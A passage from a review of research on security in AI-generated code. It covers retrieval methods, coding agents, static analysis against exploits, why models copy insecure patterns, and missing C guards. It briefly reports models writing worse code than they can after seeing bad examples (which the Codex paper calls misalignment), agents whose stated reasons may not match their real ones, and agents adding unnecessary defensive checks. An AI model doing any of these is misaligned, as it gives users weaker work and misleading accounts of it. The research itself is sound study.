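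With the two security methods, the model more often ignored a safeguard in the context or called it in a way that didn't stop the exploit. This happened in 21.3 of every 100 programs, compared with 10.7 with the general methods. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because a model can only misuse a safeguard that is in its context. But retrieval can't solve the whole problem. In `copy_label`, for instance, a model might copy the length test from `copy_name` but put it after the call to `strcpy`.

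The labels describe what was in the context but don't prove why a program failed. The imitation label was also the least accurate, at 72% in a manual check.

For tasks whose official fix changed more than one file, 14% of the correct but exploitable programs had a guard in the new code but used an unchecked value from other code that was still vulnerable. Like the latent bugs described earlier, these faults depend on both the calling code and the code it calls.

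### What coding agents look at

A coding agent can keep searching until it finds what it needs. Yu and colleagues ran the open-source SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5.4, and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The agents could read and run the whole repository but edit only the missing region.

They wrote working code about 3 to 7 points more often than the same models did with the best retrieval method, but their secure pass rates differed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points. A typical task cost about a dollar, compared with less than ten cents for retrieval.

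The agents' searches help to explain this. The agents named something functional, such as a file format, in 71% of their queries and a security concept in 9%. Including queries with a security purpose but no security term raises the 9% to only 13%. The agents saw a relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks with an insecure example, they saw that example in 43% to 51% of runs.

| What the agent did | Secure pass rate |
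|---|---|
| Never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |
| Saw it but didn't use it | 15.8% |
| Saw it and used it | 34.5% |

These figures are only correlations, because the agents chose what to read. An agent that understands a task better may both find the safeguard and write safer code. However, in 81% of the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, it saw it before making its first edit, and the association held for those runs too.

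The size of the association is also plausible. About 41% of the agents that saw a safeguard didn't use it, so the secure pass rate among all agents that saw one was about 27%, close to the 24.8% in the separate experiment where researchers put the safeguards in the prompt.

*ContextBench* (2026), a study of bug fixing that did not measure security, found a similar gap between reading code and using it. Expert developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, and the researchers recorded what agents opened. On a subset of 500 issues, an agent called OpenHands running GPT-5 found 47% of the necessary lines, but only 20% of the lines it opened were necessary. Agents often inspected the right code and then failed to use it in the final patch. Agents with more elaborate search tools didn't consistently beat a simple agent.

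Agents therefore need a reason to look for safeguards. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) counts code as relevant if an agent has to see it before taking its next step, even when other files look more like the search query. Applied to security, this would mean that an agent searches for the rule that protects an operation before writing code that performs it. Yu and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it.

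### Retrieval in Java projects

An earlier study of Java code also found that retrieval helped correctness more than security. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models from around early 2025 to write 105 functions from 30 repositories. The basic prompt contained a description of the function and one worked example, but no code from the project. They then added to the prompt functions found by BM25, embeddings, or tracing the flow of data through the vulnerability.

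The counts below are for all five models together, out of 525 attempts, and follow from the published percentages.

| Added to the prompt | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 27 |
| BM25 | 100 | 33 |
| Embeddings | 94 | 29 |
| Data flow | 75 | 25 |

BM25 produced 32 more working functions but only six more that were also secure. With counts this small, the differences in security could easily be due to chance.

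Tracing data flow did worst in Wang and colleagues' study, but Source-sink, which also follows data, did best of the 13 methods in *A.S.E 2.0*. They suggest that their version missed helper functions and class definitions that the code needed to compile. Every prompt in *A.S.E 2.0* included the full target file, which probably supplied some of these. Source-sink is also designed to retrieve guards, and much of its gain disappeared without them.

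The choice of projects may have made retrieval look less useful for security. Wang and colleagues chose repositories because CodeQL had found many vulnerabilities in them, so searches probably returned insecure code more often than usual. They did not record how often this happened. The tasks are also unbalanced, since more than half concern *log injection*, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's log.

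The security test accepts any function that CodeQL doesn't flag. If CodeQL flags a function, several language models review the alert and can dismiss it as a false alarm. In a check of 89 alerts, this review removed most false alarms, but it can't catch vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed.

### When static analysis and exploits disagree

The choice of security test can change which retrieval method looks best. Yu and colleagues tested the same 28,984 working programs with static analysis and with exploits, and the two tests gave conflicting results for 36.8% of them.

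| | Resisted the exploit | Fell to the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploit broke. It classified 48% of the working programs as secure, but only 24% resisted the exploit. It also flagged 27% of the programs that resisted. Some of those warnings may be false, but others may point to real flaws that the exploit didn't trigger.

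An analyser can miss a flaw when a guard is present but slightly wrong. In `copy_label`, the test should reject any label where `strlen(it->label) >= LABEL_MAX`. If the model writes `>` instead of `>=`, a label of exactly 32 characters gets through, and its final zero byte is written one position past the end of the buffer. An analyser that only looks for a length check would find one and miss the flaw.

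Testing with a single exploit could miss the same mistake. The faulty test still rejects the 40-character label from the earlier exploit, so only a 32-character label would reveal the problem. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three more versions of each exploit. The new versions broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original.

The two tests also ranked the 13 retrieval methods differently. Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.56, meaning that roughly 17 of the 78 pairs of methods were ordered differently by the two tests. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while Source-sink and the code chosen by Claude Code did better when tested with exploits. A team that relied on static analysis alone might choose a retrieval method that makes code look more defensive without making it equally hard to exploit.

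Even several analysers used together can miss a substantial number of vulnerabilities, according to evaluations that *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) cites.

### Why build-only scores are not comparable

*A.S.E 2.0* gives a secure pass rate of 26.2% for memory-safety tasks with the marked safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% with secure similar code in the ETH Zurich study. These rates aren't directly comparable because the ETH study used newer models, chose tasks with closely similar code in the repository, and counted C and C++ code as working if the project built.

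The effect of that last choice can be large. Let *F* be the share of programs that pass the functional tests and *S* the share that also resist the exploit. If a study required only a successful build, its score would be

*S* + *u*,

where *u* is the share of programs that build and resist the exploit but fail the functional tests. The value of *u* can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − *F*. For the target file alone in *A.S.E 2.0*, *F* is 56.9% and *S* is 12.6%, so a build-only score for exactly the same programs could be anywhere from 12.6% to 55.7%. The published figures don't say where in this range it would fall.

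Broken programs often look secure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes web applications whose failures stop exploits from reaching the server, which lowers the rate of successful attacks without making the code safer. Static analysis can also rate broken code as secure. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from PromSec, a security method, as secure, but only 15.5% counted as secure when it also had to work and satisfy several analysers.

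Even differences between two contexts are not fully comparable across studies. When Yu and colleagues removed a safeguard, about four in ten of the lost secure programs stopped working properly rather than becoming exploitable. A study that checked only whether programs built and resisted the exploit would still count any of these that did both as successes, so it would report a smaller loss from the same change.

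## Why models copy what they see

The experiments show that similar code changes what a model writes, but they don't show why. There are four plausible explanations. The model may copy patterns of tokens from the context. It may infer what kind of project it is reading and write what such a project would contain. Its training may have taught it to follow a project's conventions. Or the context may contain facts that the model needs and could not otherwise predict. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions, and experiments have already contradicted some of those predictions.

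### The 2021 Codex evaluation

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) studied this question before Lin and colleagues noticed the pattern in C. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. A version of it powered Copilot. They tested whether Codex wrote worse code after reading bad code.

Researchers tested the language model Codex on 158 short Python problems from HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes a function from its header and description. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a mistyped character. They then gave Codex every problem in three ways: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, and with no examples. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

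Codex wrote more incorrect programs after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap was wider for larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment. They defined a model as misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and identify which of the two the user wants. A model counts as capable of something if a better prompt, a little extra training or a direct change to its internals can bring out the behaviour. The prompts with correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. There was less evidence that it could identify what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise a request for correct code, but they did not test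 this.

The buggy prompts might have been so unlike the training data that they confused Codex and left it unable to write good code, which is a different problem from misalignment. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They had also chosen bugs that should be common there, in programs that compile and often run but give a wrong answer. The gap widened with model size, which gives their view some support. Larger models usually cope better with unusual input, so confusion alone should have made the gap narrower for them.

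"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" attributes this copying to the training objective. Codex had learned to continue a file the way files on GitHub continue, so the paper expects it to "complete confused code with confused code, insecure code with insecure code". This does not explain how the network does the copying.

### Copying patterns of tokens

Language models contain many *attention heads*, components that collect information from earlier positions in the text. Some of them, called *induction heads*, continue repeated sequences. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head predicts B.

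Suppose a model has read a guarded function and has just written the last line below in a new one:

```c
out = malloc(NAME_MAX);
if (out == NULL)
    return NULL;
/* ... later, in the new function ... */
out = malloc(LABEL_MAX);
```

The string `);`, which we assume is a single token, comes just before `if` in the old function and is also the last token the model has written. Predicting the next token takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a head at `if` copies the identity of the previous token, so the model's internal state at that position records that `);` came first. In the later layer, an induction head at the new `);` uses this record to find that position and raises the probability of `if`.

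Once the model has written `if`, the same process can supply `(`. The token after that is ambiguous, because one earlier `(` comes before `NAME_MAX` and another before `out`. Larger models can resolve this by matching a longer sequence, here `if (`. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction in larger models is more complex but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences. The process doesn't depend on the guard's purpose, so if the old function had gone straight from `malloc` to `memset`, the same heads would have raised the probability of `memset`.

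If induction heads are responsible, copied code should closely match its source, and other heads should contribute little. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested both predictions, though with unfinished Python functions instead of guards. A function with a description but no body could be part of a programming exercise, and models sometimes fill it with a placeholder such as `# Your code here` instead of a solution. The researchers put one other function above the unfinished one and varied the added function's body.

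When the neighbouring function contained a placeholder, the models usually copied it. Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of placeholder on 23 comparable models. For each kind, the median model's first line was identical to the neighbouring function's on 93% to 98% of tasks. A different placeholder appeared on at most 0.2% of tasks. If the models had only concluded that the file was an exercise, they would sometimes have written their own usual placeholder.

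Although this copying was nearly exact, induction heads did little of it. In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues switched off the 16 heads that drew most on the neighbour's body, which were 2% to 4% of all heads. This removed 28% to 58% of the neighbour's influence, while switching off random sets of 16 heads removed at most 4%. Induction heads accounted for only 7% to 13% of the total effect of individual heads.

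Models also have heads that copy something more abstract than tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words or names as units of meaning. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-3-8B and asked it to repeat a short Python loop, the model rewrote the loop more compactly but kept its meaning. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract variables. Heads like these could let a model turn a check on `name` into a check on `label`, which exact copying could not do.

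Learning a task from worked examples also seems to depend less on induction heads than researchers once thought. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which build a compact representation of the task being demonstrated. It tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on tasks in ordinary language. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance far more than disabling induction heads. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads was about as harmful as disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed on. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

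None of these studies traced how a model copies a C guard. But GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the OpenSC guard with the same log message and error code, which looks like the near-exact copying that Zhang and colleagues measured.

### Inferring the kind of project

The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats a model as if it had learned about many kinds of document and used the context to work out which kind it is reading. Let *k* stand for a kind of project. If the context *c* matters only for what it reveals about *k*, the probability of a guard in the next function is

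P(guard | *c*) = Σ P(*k* | *c*) × P(guard | *k*),

where the sum covers every kind of project.

Suppose there are only two kinds. Careful projects guard 90% of their functions, careless ones guard 20%, and the two are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Functions in the context | Project is careful | Next function has a guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One guarded | 82% | 77% |
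| Two guarded | 95% | 87% |
| One unguarded | 11% | 28% |

A single function therefore makes a difference of almost 50 points, and a second guarded one adds less than the first. The effect also depends on the share of careful projects. If 95% of projects were careful, one guarded function would raise the chance of a guard by only about 3 points, while one unguarded function would lower it by about 17. A bad example would then affect a model that usually writes guards more than a good example would.

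Training rewards accurate predictions, and real files tend to be consistent, so a network that predicts well will behave somewhat as if it carried out this calculation, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

Zhang and colleagues found that unfinished functions tend to occur together in a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub. A function with a description was unfinished 12.6% of the time if its file contained another unfinished function, and 0.4% of the time otherwise. They then had models continue real files at points shortly after an unfinished function. The median model left the next function unfinished 34.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% in the real files. Some of this match may come from memorization, since about 41% of the models' first lines were identical to the real ones. Most of the placeholders that models wrote in unfinished functions also repeated the nearest one, so the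 models may match the real rate by copying.

Cues that contain nothing to copy are a better test of the Bayesian account. Zhang and colleagues put a comment containing a file path above the task and changed one word of the path, for example from `hw3/solution.py` to `hw3/starter.py`. This made placeholders more common in all 23 models, by a median of 16.6 points. In the three models they examined internally, the comment's effect depended mostly on attention in the first half of the network, while the neighbouring function's effect depended mostly on attention in the second half. Inference and copying therefore seem to be separate processes, at least in small models.

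The Codex result also looks more like inference than copying. The buggy examples solved other problems, so Codex could rarely have copied their mistakes directly, but it still made more mistakes of its own.

Security experiments count against a broad version of this explanation. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, insecure neighbouring code mostly led to more flaws of its own type. If models mainly treated an insecure example as a sign of a careless project, their new code should have become less secure in every way. The Bayesian account can explain the result by assuming narrower kinds of project, such as projects that don't check the length of a path. But its predictions are then almost the same as those of pattern copying, which makes it very hard to refute.

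Later training might explain why Codex seemed to pick up general sloppiness and current agents don't. Codex had learned only to continue text, while developers also train current agents to follow instructions and complete tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three instruction-trained models wrote no placeholders when they could answer freely in a chat, but one of them still wrote placeholders on 37% of tasks when the prompt supplied the beginning of the code.

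Missing guards may be harder to train away than placeholders. Users notice a placeholder at once and any test exposes it, but an unguarded function can pass the tests, and users can be happy with it.

### Following the project's conventions

A model may also have learned to treat matching the project as part of doing the job well. Developers further train models on examples of good answers and reward answers that people prefer or that pass tests. Good code usually fits in with the code around it, so this training could create a general preference for matching the project. An agent with this preference would leave out a guard that the surrounding code lacks for the same reason that it copies the project's indentation.

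Instructions should be able to change a preference of this kind. In the ETH Zurich study, instructions did change how much the agents copied, though they had less effect on GLM 5.3 than on the Claude and GPT agents.

This doesn't rule out the other explanations. Under the Bayesian explanation, a request for secure code also makes secure code a more likely continuation. No instruction closed the gap completely, so any preference either outweighed the instructions or was not the only cause.

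When asked, the agents usually said they had followed other code, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause. Sun and colleagues describe a "misalignment between knowledge and behavior". Chen and colleagues made the same claim in 2021, but Sun and colleagues have better evidence because their agents identified most of the faults when asked, while Chen and colleagues had to assume part of what Codex could do.

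A more direct test would use a project whose written rules conflict with its code. For example, the contributor's guide could require every function to check its arguments, while none of the similar functions in the repository do. An agent that prefers to follow conventions should follow the guide if it has read it, whereas one that copies patterns should follow the code. None of the experiments covered here included this test, and none traced a preference for conventions to training. Of the four explanations, a preference for conventions has the least direct support.

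### Facts that only the project contains

Some of the benefit of good examples comes from the facts they supply about a project, rather than from imitation. Even a skilled programmer new to openNDS and OpenEMR would have to look up which permission protects a page in OpenEMR, or what openNDS's allocator `safe_calloc` does on failure, since its name doesn't make that clear.

If examples work by supplying facts, they should help most when a safeguard is specific to the project. The access-control results in *A.S.E 2.0* fit this prediction. The harm from renaming safeguards also fits, because the name may contain some of the information.

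Stating facts in words should also help a model about as much as showing them in code, but in Zhong and Wang's experiment, written rules helped GPT-3.5 little. Newer models follow written instructions better, so this result may no longer hold.

The harm from bad examples is harder to explain as a lack of information, because researchers at ETH Zurich made sure that both versions of each repository contained enough information for an agent to write secure code. However, C projects often check a value on only one side of an interface, so a model may take a missing length test in one function as evidence that the function's callers have already tested the length. A model that then left the test out of `copy_label` would be drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence.

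This may account for some of the faults, but probably not most. The agents could have opened the calling code to see whether it checked the value. When asked to review their work, they usually identified the missing check as a bug instead of arguing that the caller should do it.

Much of the benefit of good examples probably comes from the information they give the model, especially about rules that only one project uses. The harm from bad examples seems to come more from the model copying specific patterns, and a preference for following conventions may strengthen that copying.

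### Whether models represent nullability and vulnerability

A model might copy unsafe code because nothing inside it distinguishes safe code from unsafe code. Researchers can test this by training simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the model's *activations*, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a probe can predict from the activations whether code is safe, the activations contain information about safety, although the model may not use it.

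Nullability, meaning whether a value can be NULL or its equivalent in another language, is the property closest to pointer guards. dmodel's *how language models understand nullability* tested models of different sizes, at different stages of training, on 15 small programs. The models learned to handle nullable values within a small stretch of code before they could follow them through a whole program. An internal representation of nullability also developed as model size and training increased. A probe could extract this representation and mark which variables a model treated as nullable.

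The tests relied partly on Python's type rules, so their results may not carry over exactly to C. If they do, a model could represent that `out` may be NULL just after `malloc` but fail to represent whether a distant caller passes a NULL item, a failure that produces latent bugs.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for signs of vulnerability in C code. They ran eight open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Let **v** and **s** be a model's activations for the vulnerable and the fixed version, and let **v̄** and **s̄** be their averages over the training pairs. The direction from fixed to vulnerable code is

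**d** = (**v̄** − **s̄**) / |**v̄** − **s̄**|,

and the model ranks a new pair correctly if (**v** − **s**) · **d** > 0.

On the main set of 1,618 pairs, this worked for 87% to 88% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50% by chance. Classifying one piece of code by itself was much harder. A probe given a random vulnerable sample and a random secure one scored the vulnerable one higher only about 65% of the time. Probes were much better at identifying the type of weakness in code already known to be vulnerable.

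The ranking result may overstate what the models represent. Every pair consists of code before and after a fix, so the direction could partly reflect how edited code differs from unedited code. Still, the contrast may help explain why agents can miss a fault while writing and find it in review. A model reviewing a proposed change sees the code before and after, but a model writing a new function has no fixed version to compare it with. Nearby guarded code might substitute for the missing comparison, but this is speculation because Melo and colleagues examined code without its surroundings.

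The direction also worked across types of weakness. For example, a direction learned from memory-safety flaws correctly ranked most pairs involving leaked information. If bad examples worked by pushing the model along this shared direction, they should cause flaws of many types. But agents mostly copied the type of flaw they were shown, which suggests a more specific process, although the agents were much larger models than the ones in which this direction was found.

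Activations can also contain information that has little influence on the output. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python answers from Llama-3.1-8B and studied five types of weakness. Probes on whole layers of the network distinguished safe from vulnerable answers with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type. They then switched off individual attention heads and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the safe answer. The heads with the largest effect were not the ones where a probe worked best, and for every type of weakness the correlation between a head's effect and its probe accuracy was close to zero.

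Yan and Yao then adjusted the influential heads while the model wrote. One adjustment pushed towards safe code and another towards correct code. With both adjustments, the share of programs that CodeQL flagged fell by 26.9 points on average, and the share that a language model judged correct rose by 7.5 points. For unsafe deserialisation, a flaw in which loading stored data can run an attacker's code, the flagged share fell from 64.7% to zero. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts the model only when a probe detects a risk of a particular flaw.

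Changing a model's internals in this way counts, by Chen and colleagues' definition, as evidence that the model could already write the safer code. These experiments therefore make it less likely that models copy insecure code simply out of ignorance, at least for common weaknesses. A next step would be to run a probe while a model writes `copy_label`, once after a guarded `copy_name` and once after an unguarded one. If the signal of vulnerability is equally strong both times, the bad example has overridden it. If the signal is weaker after the unguarded function, the example has changed what the model treats as safe.

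## What models do when no similar code is in view

When the prompt contains no similar code, any guards a model writes must come from its training and the wording of the request. Lin and colleagues could not tell what memory-safety practice GPT models followed in this situation. Later studies found that models have habits, such as testing many pointers and leaving size calculations unguarded, but none found a model with a consistent memory-safety practice.

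### How to recognise a practice

Suppose a researcher gives a model only the header and a description of the function `copy_label`, and the model writes code that checks the result of `malloc`. The check could be a habit or chance. If it is a habit, it should appear again when the model writes the function several more times, when the researcher rewords the request, and when the task changes to an equivalent one such as `copy_name`.

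A practice also needs consistent rules. If `copy_label` returns NULL on failure and the caller owns the copy, code the same model writes to call it should test for NULL and free the copy. A model might check every allocation for failure and still return NULL from one function, end the program in another and return an error code from a third. A programmer who combined these functions would have to work out how each one handles failure.

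An average failure rate can't show whether a model has a habit. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that it includes the guard in task *i*. Two independent versions of that function agree, because both have the guard or both lack it, with probability

*p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)².

Two versions agree half the time if *p*ᵢ is 0.5 for every task, but always agree if *p*ᵢ is 1 for half the tasks and 0 for the rest. The model guards 50% of its functions in both cases, so a benchmark that reports only this average would give both the same score. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) similarly criticizes security benchmarks, most of which judge programs one at a time and do not check whether a model repeats the same flaw.

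### Local checks and size calculations

Some guards need very little information. After `out = malloc(LABEL_MAX);`, a model can write `if (out == NULL)` without reading anything else. To free a structure, it needs to know every field and which ones the structure owns, and this is where the generated openNDS function went wrong. A size calculation can require even more, as this fragment shows:

```c
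int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
if (buf == NULL)
    return NULL;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    buf[i] = read_value(fd);
```

Suppose that sizes on this machine have 32 bits, that an `int` takes 4 bytes, and that *n* is 2³⁰ + 1. The product is 2³² + 4, which is too large for 32 bits, so the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³², which is 4. `malloc` reserves 4 bytes and returns a valid pointer. The NULL test passes, and the loop writes outside the buffer from its second step onwards. The missing guard belongs before the allocation:

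```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int))
    return NULL;
```

With 64-bit sizes, the product wraps around only if *n* is at least 2⁶², which is impossible if *n* comes from an unsigned 32-bit field. Whether the program needs this guard therefore depends on the machine, the type of *n* and the callers. A model writing one function from a short description may have none of this information.

### Pointer tests, missing and unnecessary

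Early studies found many missing NULL tests. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that 91.8% of the vulnerable programs ChatGPT wrote for algorithm problems did not test for NULL after allocating memory. When they gave ChatGPT the analyser's warning, it corrected every program in their sample. In *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), NULL dereferences made up 45% of the violations in C programs by CodeLlama-13B, more than any other type.

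GPT-4o added extra pointer guards in Lin and colleagues' study, which suggests that some later models had a different habit, but not a reliable one. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's code with developers' code for the same changes to open-source projects. Static analysis flagged 160% more issues in GPT-4o's code than in the developers' code, including NULL dereferences.

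Results from small C exercises look better. In *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024) adapted 100 short Python exercises to C and gave them to Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They then checked the resulting programs with Infer, Meta's static analyser. Infer flagged 28 of 356 programs, and the share with no warning ranged from 87% to 96% across the models. NULL dereference was the only type of fault that Infer found in all four models' code.

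However, the exercises gave the models few chances to make memory errors. In the journal version, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) explain that when an exercise returned a list or string, the test code could allocate the buffer and pass it in. The model then doesn't have to choose a size, check that the allocation succeeded or decide which code frees the memory. The prompt also asked for safe code, so the results don't show what the models do by default. Depending on the model, only 46% to 65% of the programs passed the functional tests.

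Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, used tasks more likely to expose flaws. They wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's examples of weaknesses in C and C++, and gave them to ten models, all now obsolete, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. CodeQL found unchecked return values and unchecked copies into buffers in the code of all ten. An unchecked return value can come from any function, not just `malloc`, but the missing check is as local as a missing `malloc` check.

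Newer models sometimes add unnecessary checks. *AppForge* (2025) shows part of an Android app in which GPT-5 added null checks and fallbacks that the task didn't require. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models as coding agents and found that unnecessary defensive work was widespread, unrelated to how well a model did its tasks, and harmful to developers. An extra check can also break a program by rejecting valid input. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) treats such a check as a new bug and recommends placing checks where data enters the code rather than throughout it.

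Unnecessary code in general seems to be a smaller problem. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by coding agents and found that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unnecessary. On one benchmark, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than human developers did. These figures cover all kinds of code, so they don't show how many guards were unnecessary.

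Unnecessary guards are also hard to identify. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) labels a check overly defensive if it is absent from the reference patch, and assumes that patch is the best solution. By this standard, a useful guard that the project's developers forgot would count against the model. The number of guards is also a poor measure of safety, because a model can test `it` for NULL in every helper function and still call `strcpy` without checking the label's length.

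### *Broken by Default*

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) is the largest of these studies to examine size calculations. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 short requests each, with no project code. One request was for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them in a newly allocated array. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. All are now well behind the leading models, and several were among the cheaper models in their families even when new.

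An analyser called COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and it depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

COBALT first searches the code for risky patterns, such as a multiplication inside `malloc` with no overflow guard. It then turns the pattern into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. For an allocation, the formula asks whether some 32-bit number *n* satisfies

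*n* × sizeof(T) < *n*,

where the product wraps around at 2³². Z3 can answer with a value such as 2³⁰ + 1. Blain and Noiseux call such a flaw "formally proven", and they report 1,055 of them.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than the name suggests. When nothing restricts *n*, the formula has a solution for any array whose elements are larger than one byte. Z3 confirms that the multiplication can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, which is already clear from the missing guard. It doesn't show that any caller can supply such an *n*, or that the program will run on a machine with 32-bit sizes. Many of these flaws are latent bugs, but they could still be dangerous in a function that reads *n* from an untrusted file.

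To test whether the flaws cause real failures, Blain and Noiseux attacked seven selected programs and succeeded with six. They describe all six as memory corruption, but only three involved out-of-bounds access in C. The others were a request for an impossibly large block of memory, a password hash that was easy to crack, and an SQL injection.

Other analysers' results mostly differed from COBALT's. In a smaller set of 250 programs, six tools together caught two of the 90 flaws that Z3 had confirmed. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the tools can't detect this kind of overflow. But an analyser may also give no warning because it finds no path by which a dangerous value could reach the calculation, so the results differ partly because the tools have different standards for a warning. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and don't report how often its analyser flags safe code. Their exact percentages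 are therefore less reliable than the general finding that these models often left size calculations unguarded.

### Whether models omit the same guards consistently

Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned this omission from public C code, most of which, they say, lacks overflow guards around `malloc`. They found the unguarded multiplication in code from all seven models, which fits this explanation. If `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` mostly appears without a guard in a model's training data, the model will give the unguarded version a high probability.

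Their experiment can't show how consistently a model omits the guard. Each model answered each request once, at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. A model that would include the guard in 40% of random samples could omit it every time at this setting. The models also didn't always omit the guard, since COBALT flagged only about two thirds of the programs for memory-allocation tasks.

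In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to solve each of 851 competitive-programming problems in C++ three times. They ran the programs on the problems' public tests with two sanitizers, AddressSanitizer and one that detects undefined arithmetic. For each model, the share of programs in which a sanitizer found an error differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the three rounds. The researchers conclude that the rates are a stable property of the models.

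The rates are stable, but this isn't evidence that the same guard recurs. Each round had about 750 programs per model that compiled, and about 9% of these triggered a sanitizer. Even if every program failed independently with a 9% chance, the standard error of the rate in one round would be only about

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 750) ≈ 0.01,

or one percentage point. Averaging over hundreds of programs would therefore produce similar totals even if different programs failed each time. A comparison of the three solutions to each problem would show whether the flaws recur, but the published rates don't include one.

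In the same study, the sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the generated programs and 2.6% of human solutions to the same problems. After adjustment for how many tests each program passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for generated code. Heap buffer overflows were about ten times as common in generated programs as in human ones, and NULL errors appeared in about 0.6% of generated programs and in none of the human ones. In a smaller test, adding two clean human solutions for other problems to the prompt lowered the flagged share from 16.8% to 12.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

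A model could always omit the overflow guard without having a memory-safety practice. The omission would be part of such a practice if the model treated *n* as the caller's responsibility, said so in a comment, and checked *n* whenever it wrote the caller. None of these studies tested whether models do this.

### Missing guards in real C and C++ projects

Requests for stand-alone programs leave out the information that a real project provides. *SecRepoBench* includes project code in its 318 tasks, which come from 27 C and C++ projects. The models always saw the rest of the unfinished function. They also either received five related functions found by a word-matching search or worked as agents that could explore the whole repository. Because similar code may have been in view, the results show only whether missing guards remain common when project code is available.

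The table gives results for two models from 2025. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Setup | Working | Working and secure | Exploitable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved functions | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 36% |
| o3 with retrieved functions | 47.5% | 32.4% | 32% |
| o3 in OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30% |

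The OpenHands agent helped both models write far more working code, but about a third of that code was still exploitable. The best result of any setup was o3's 53.5%.

When o3's code in OpenHands worked but was exploitable, the most common reason was a missing check, followed by an incorrect check. In a task from hunspell, a spelling checker, the developers' fix tests whether an index is smaller than the word's length before using it. Both o3 alone and o3 as an agent left this test out, although the agent could read the code that computes the index.

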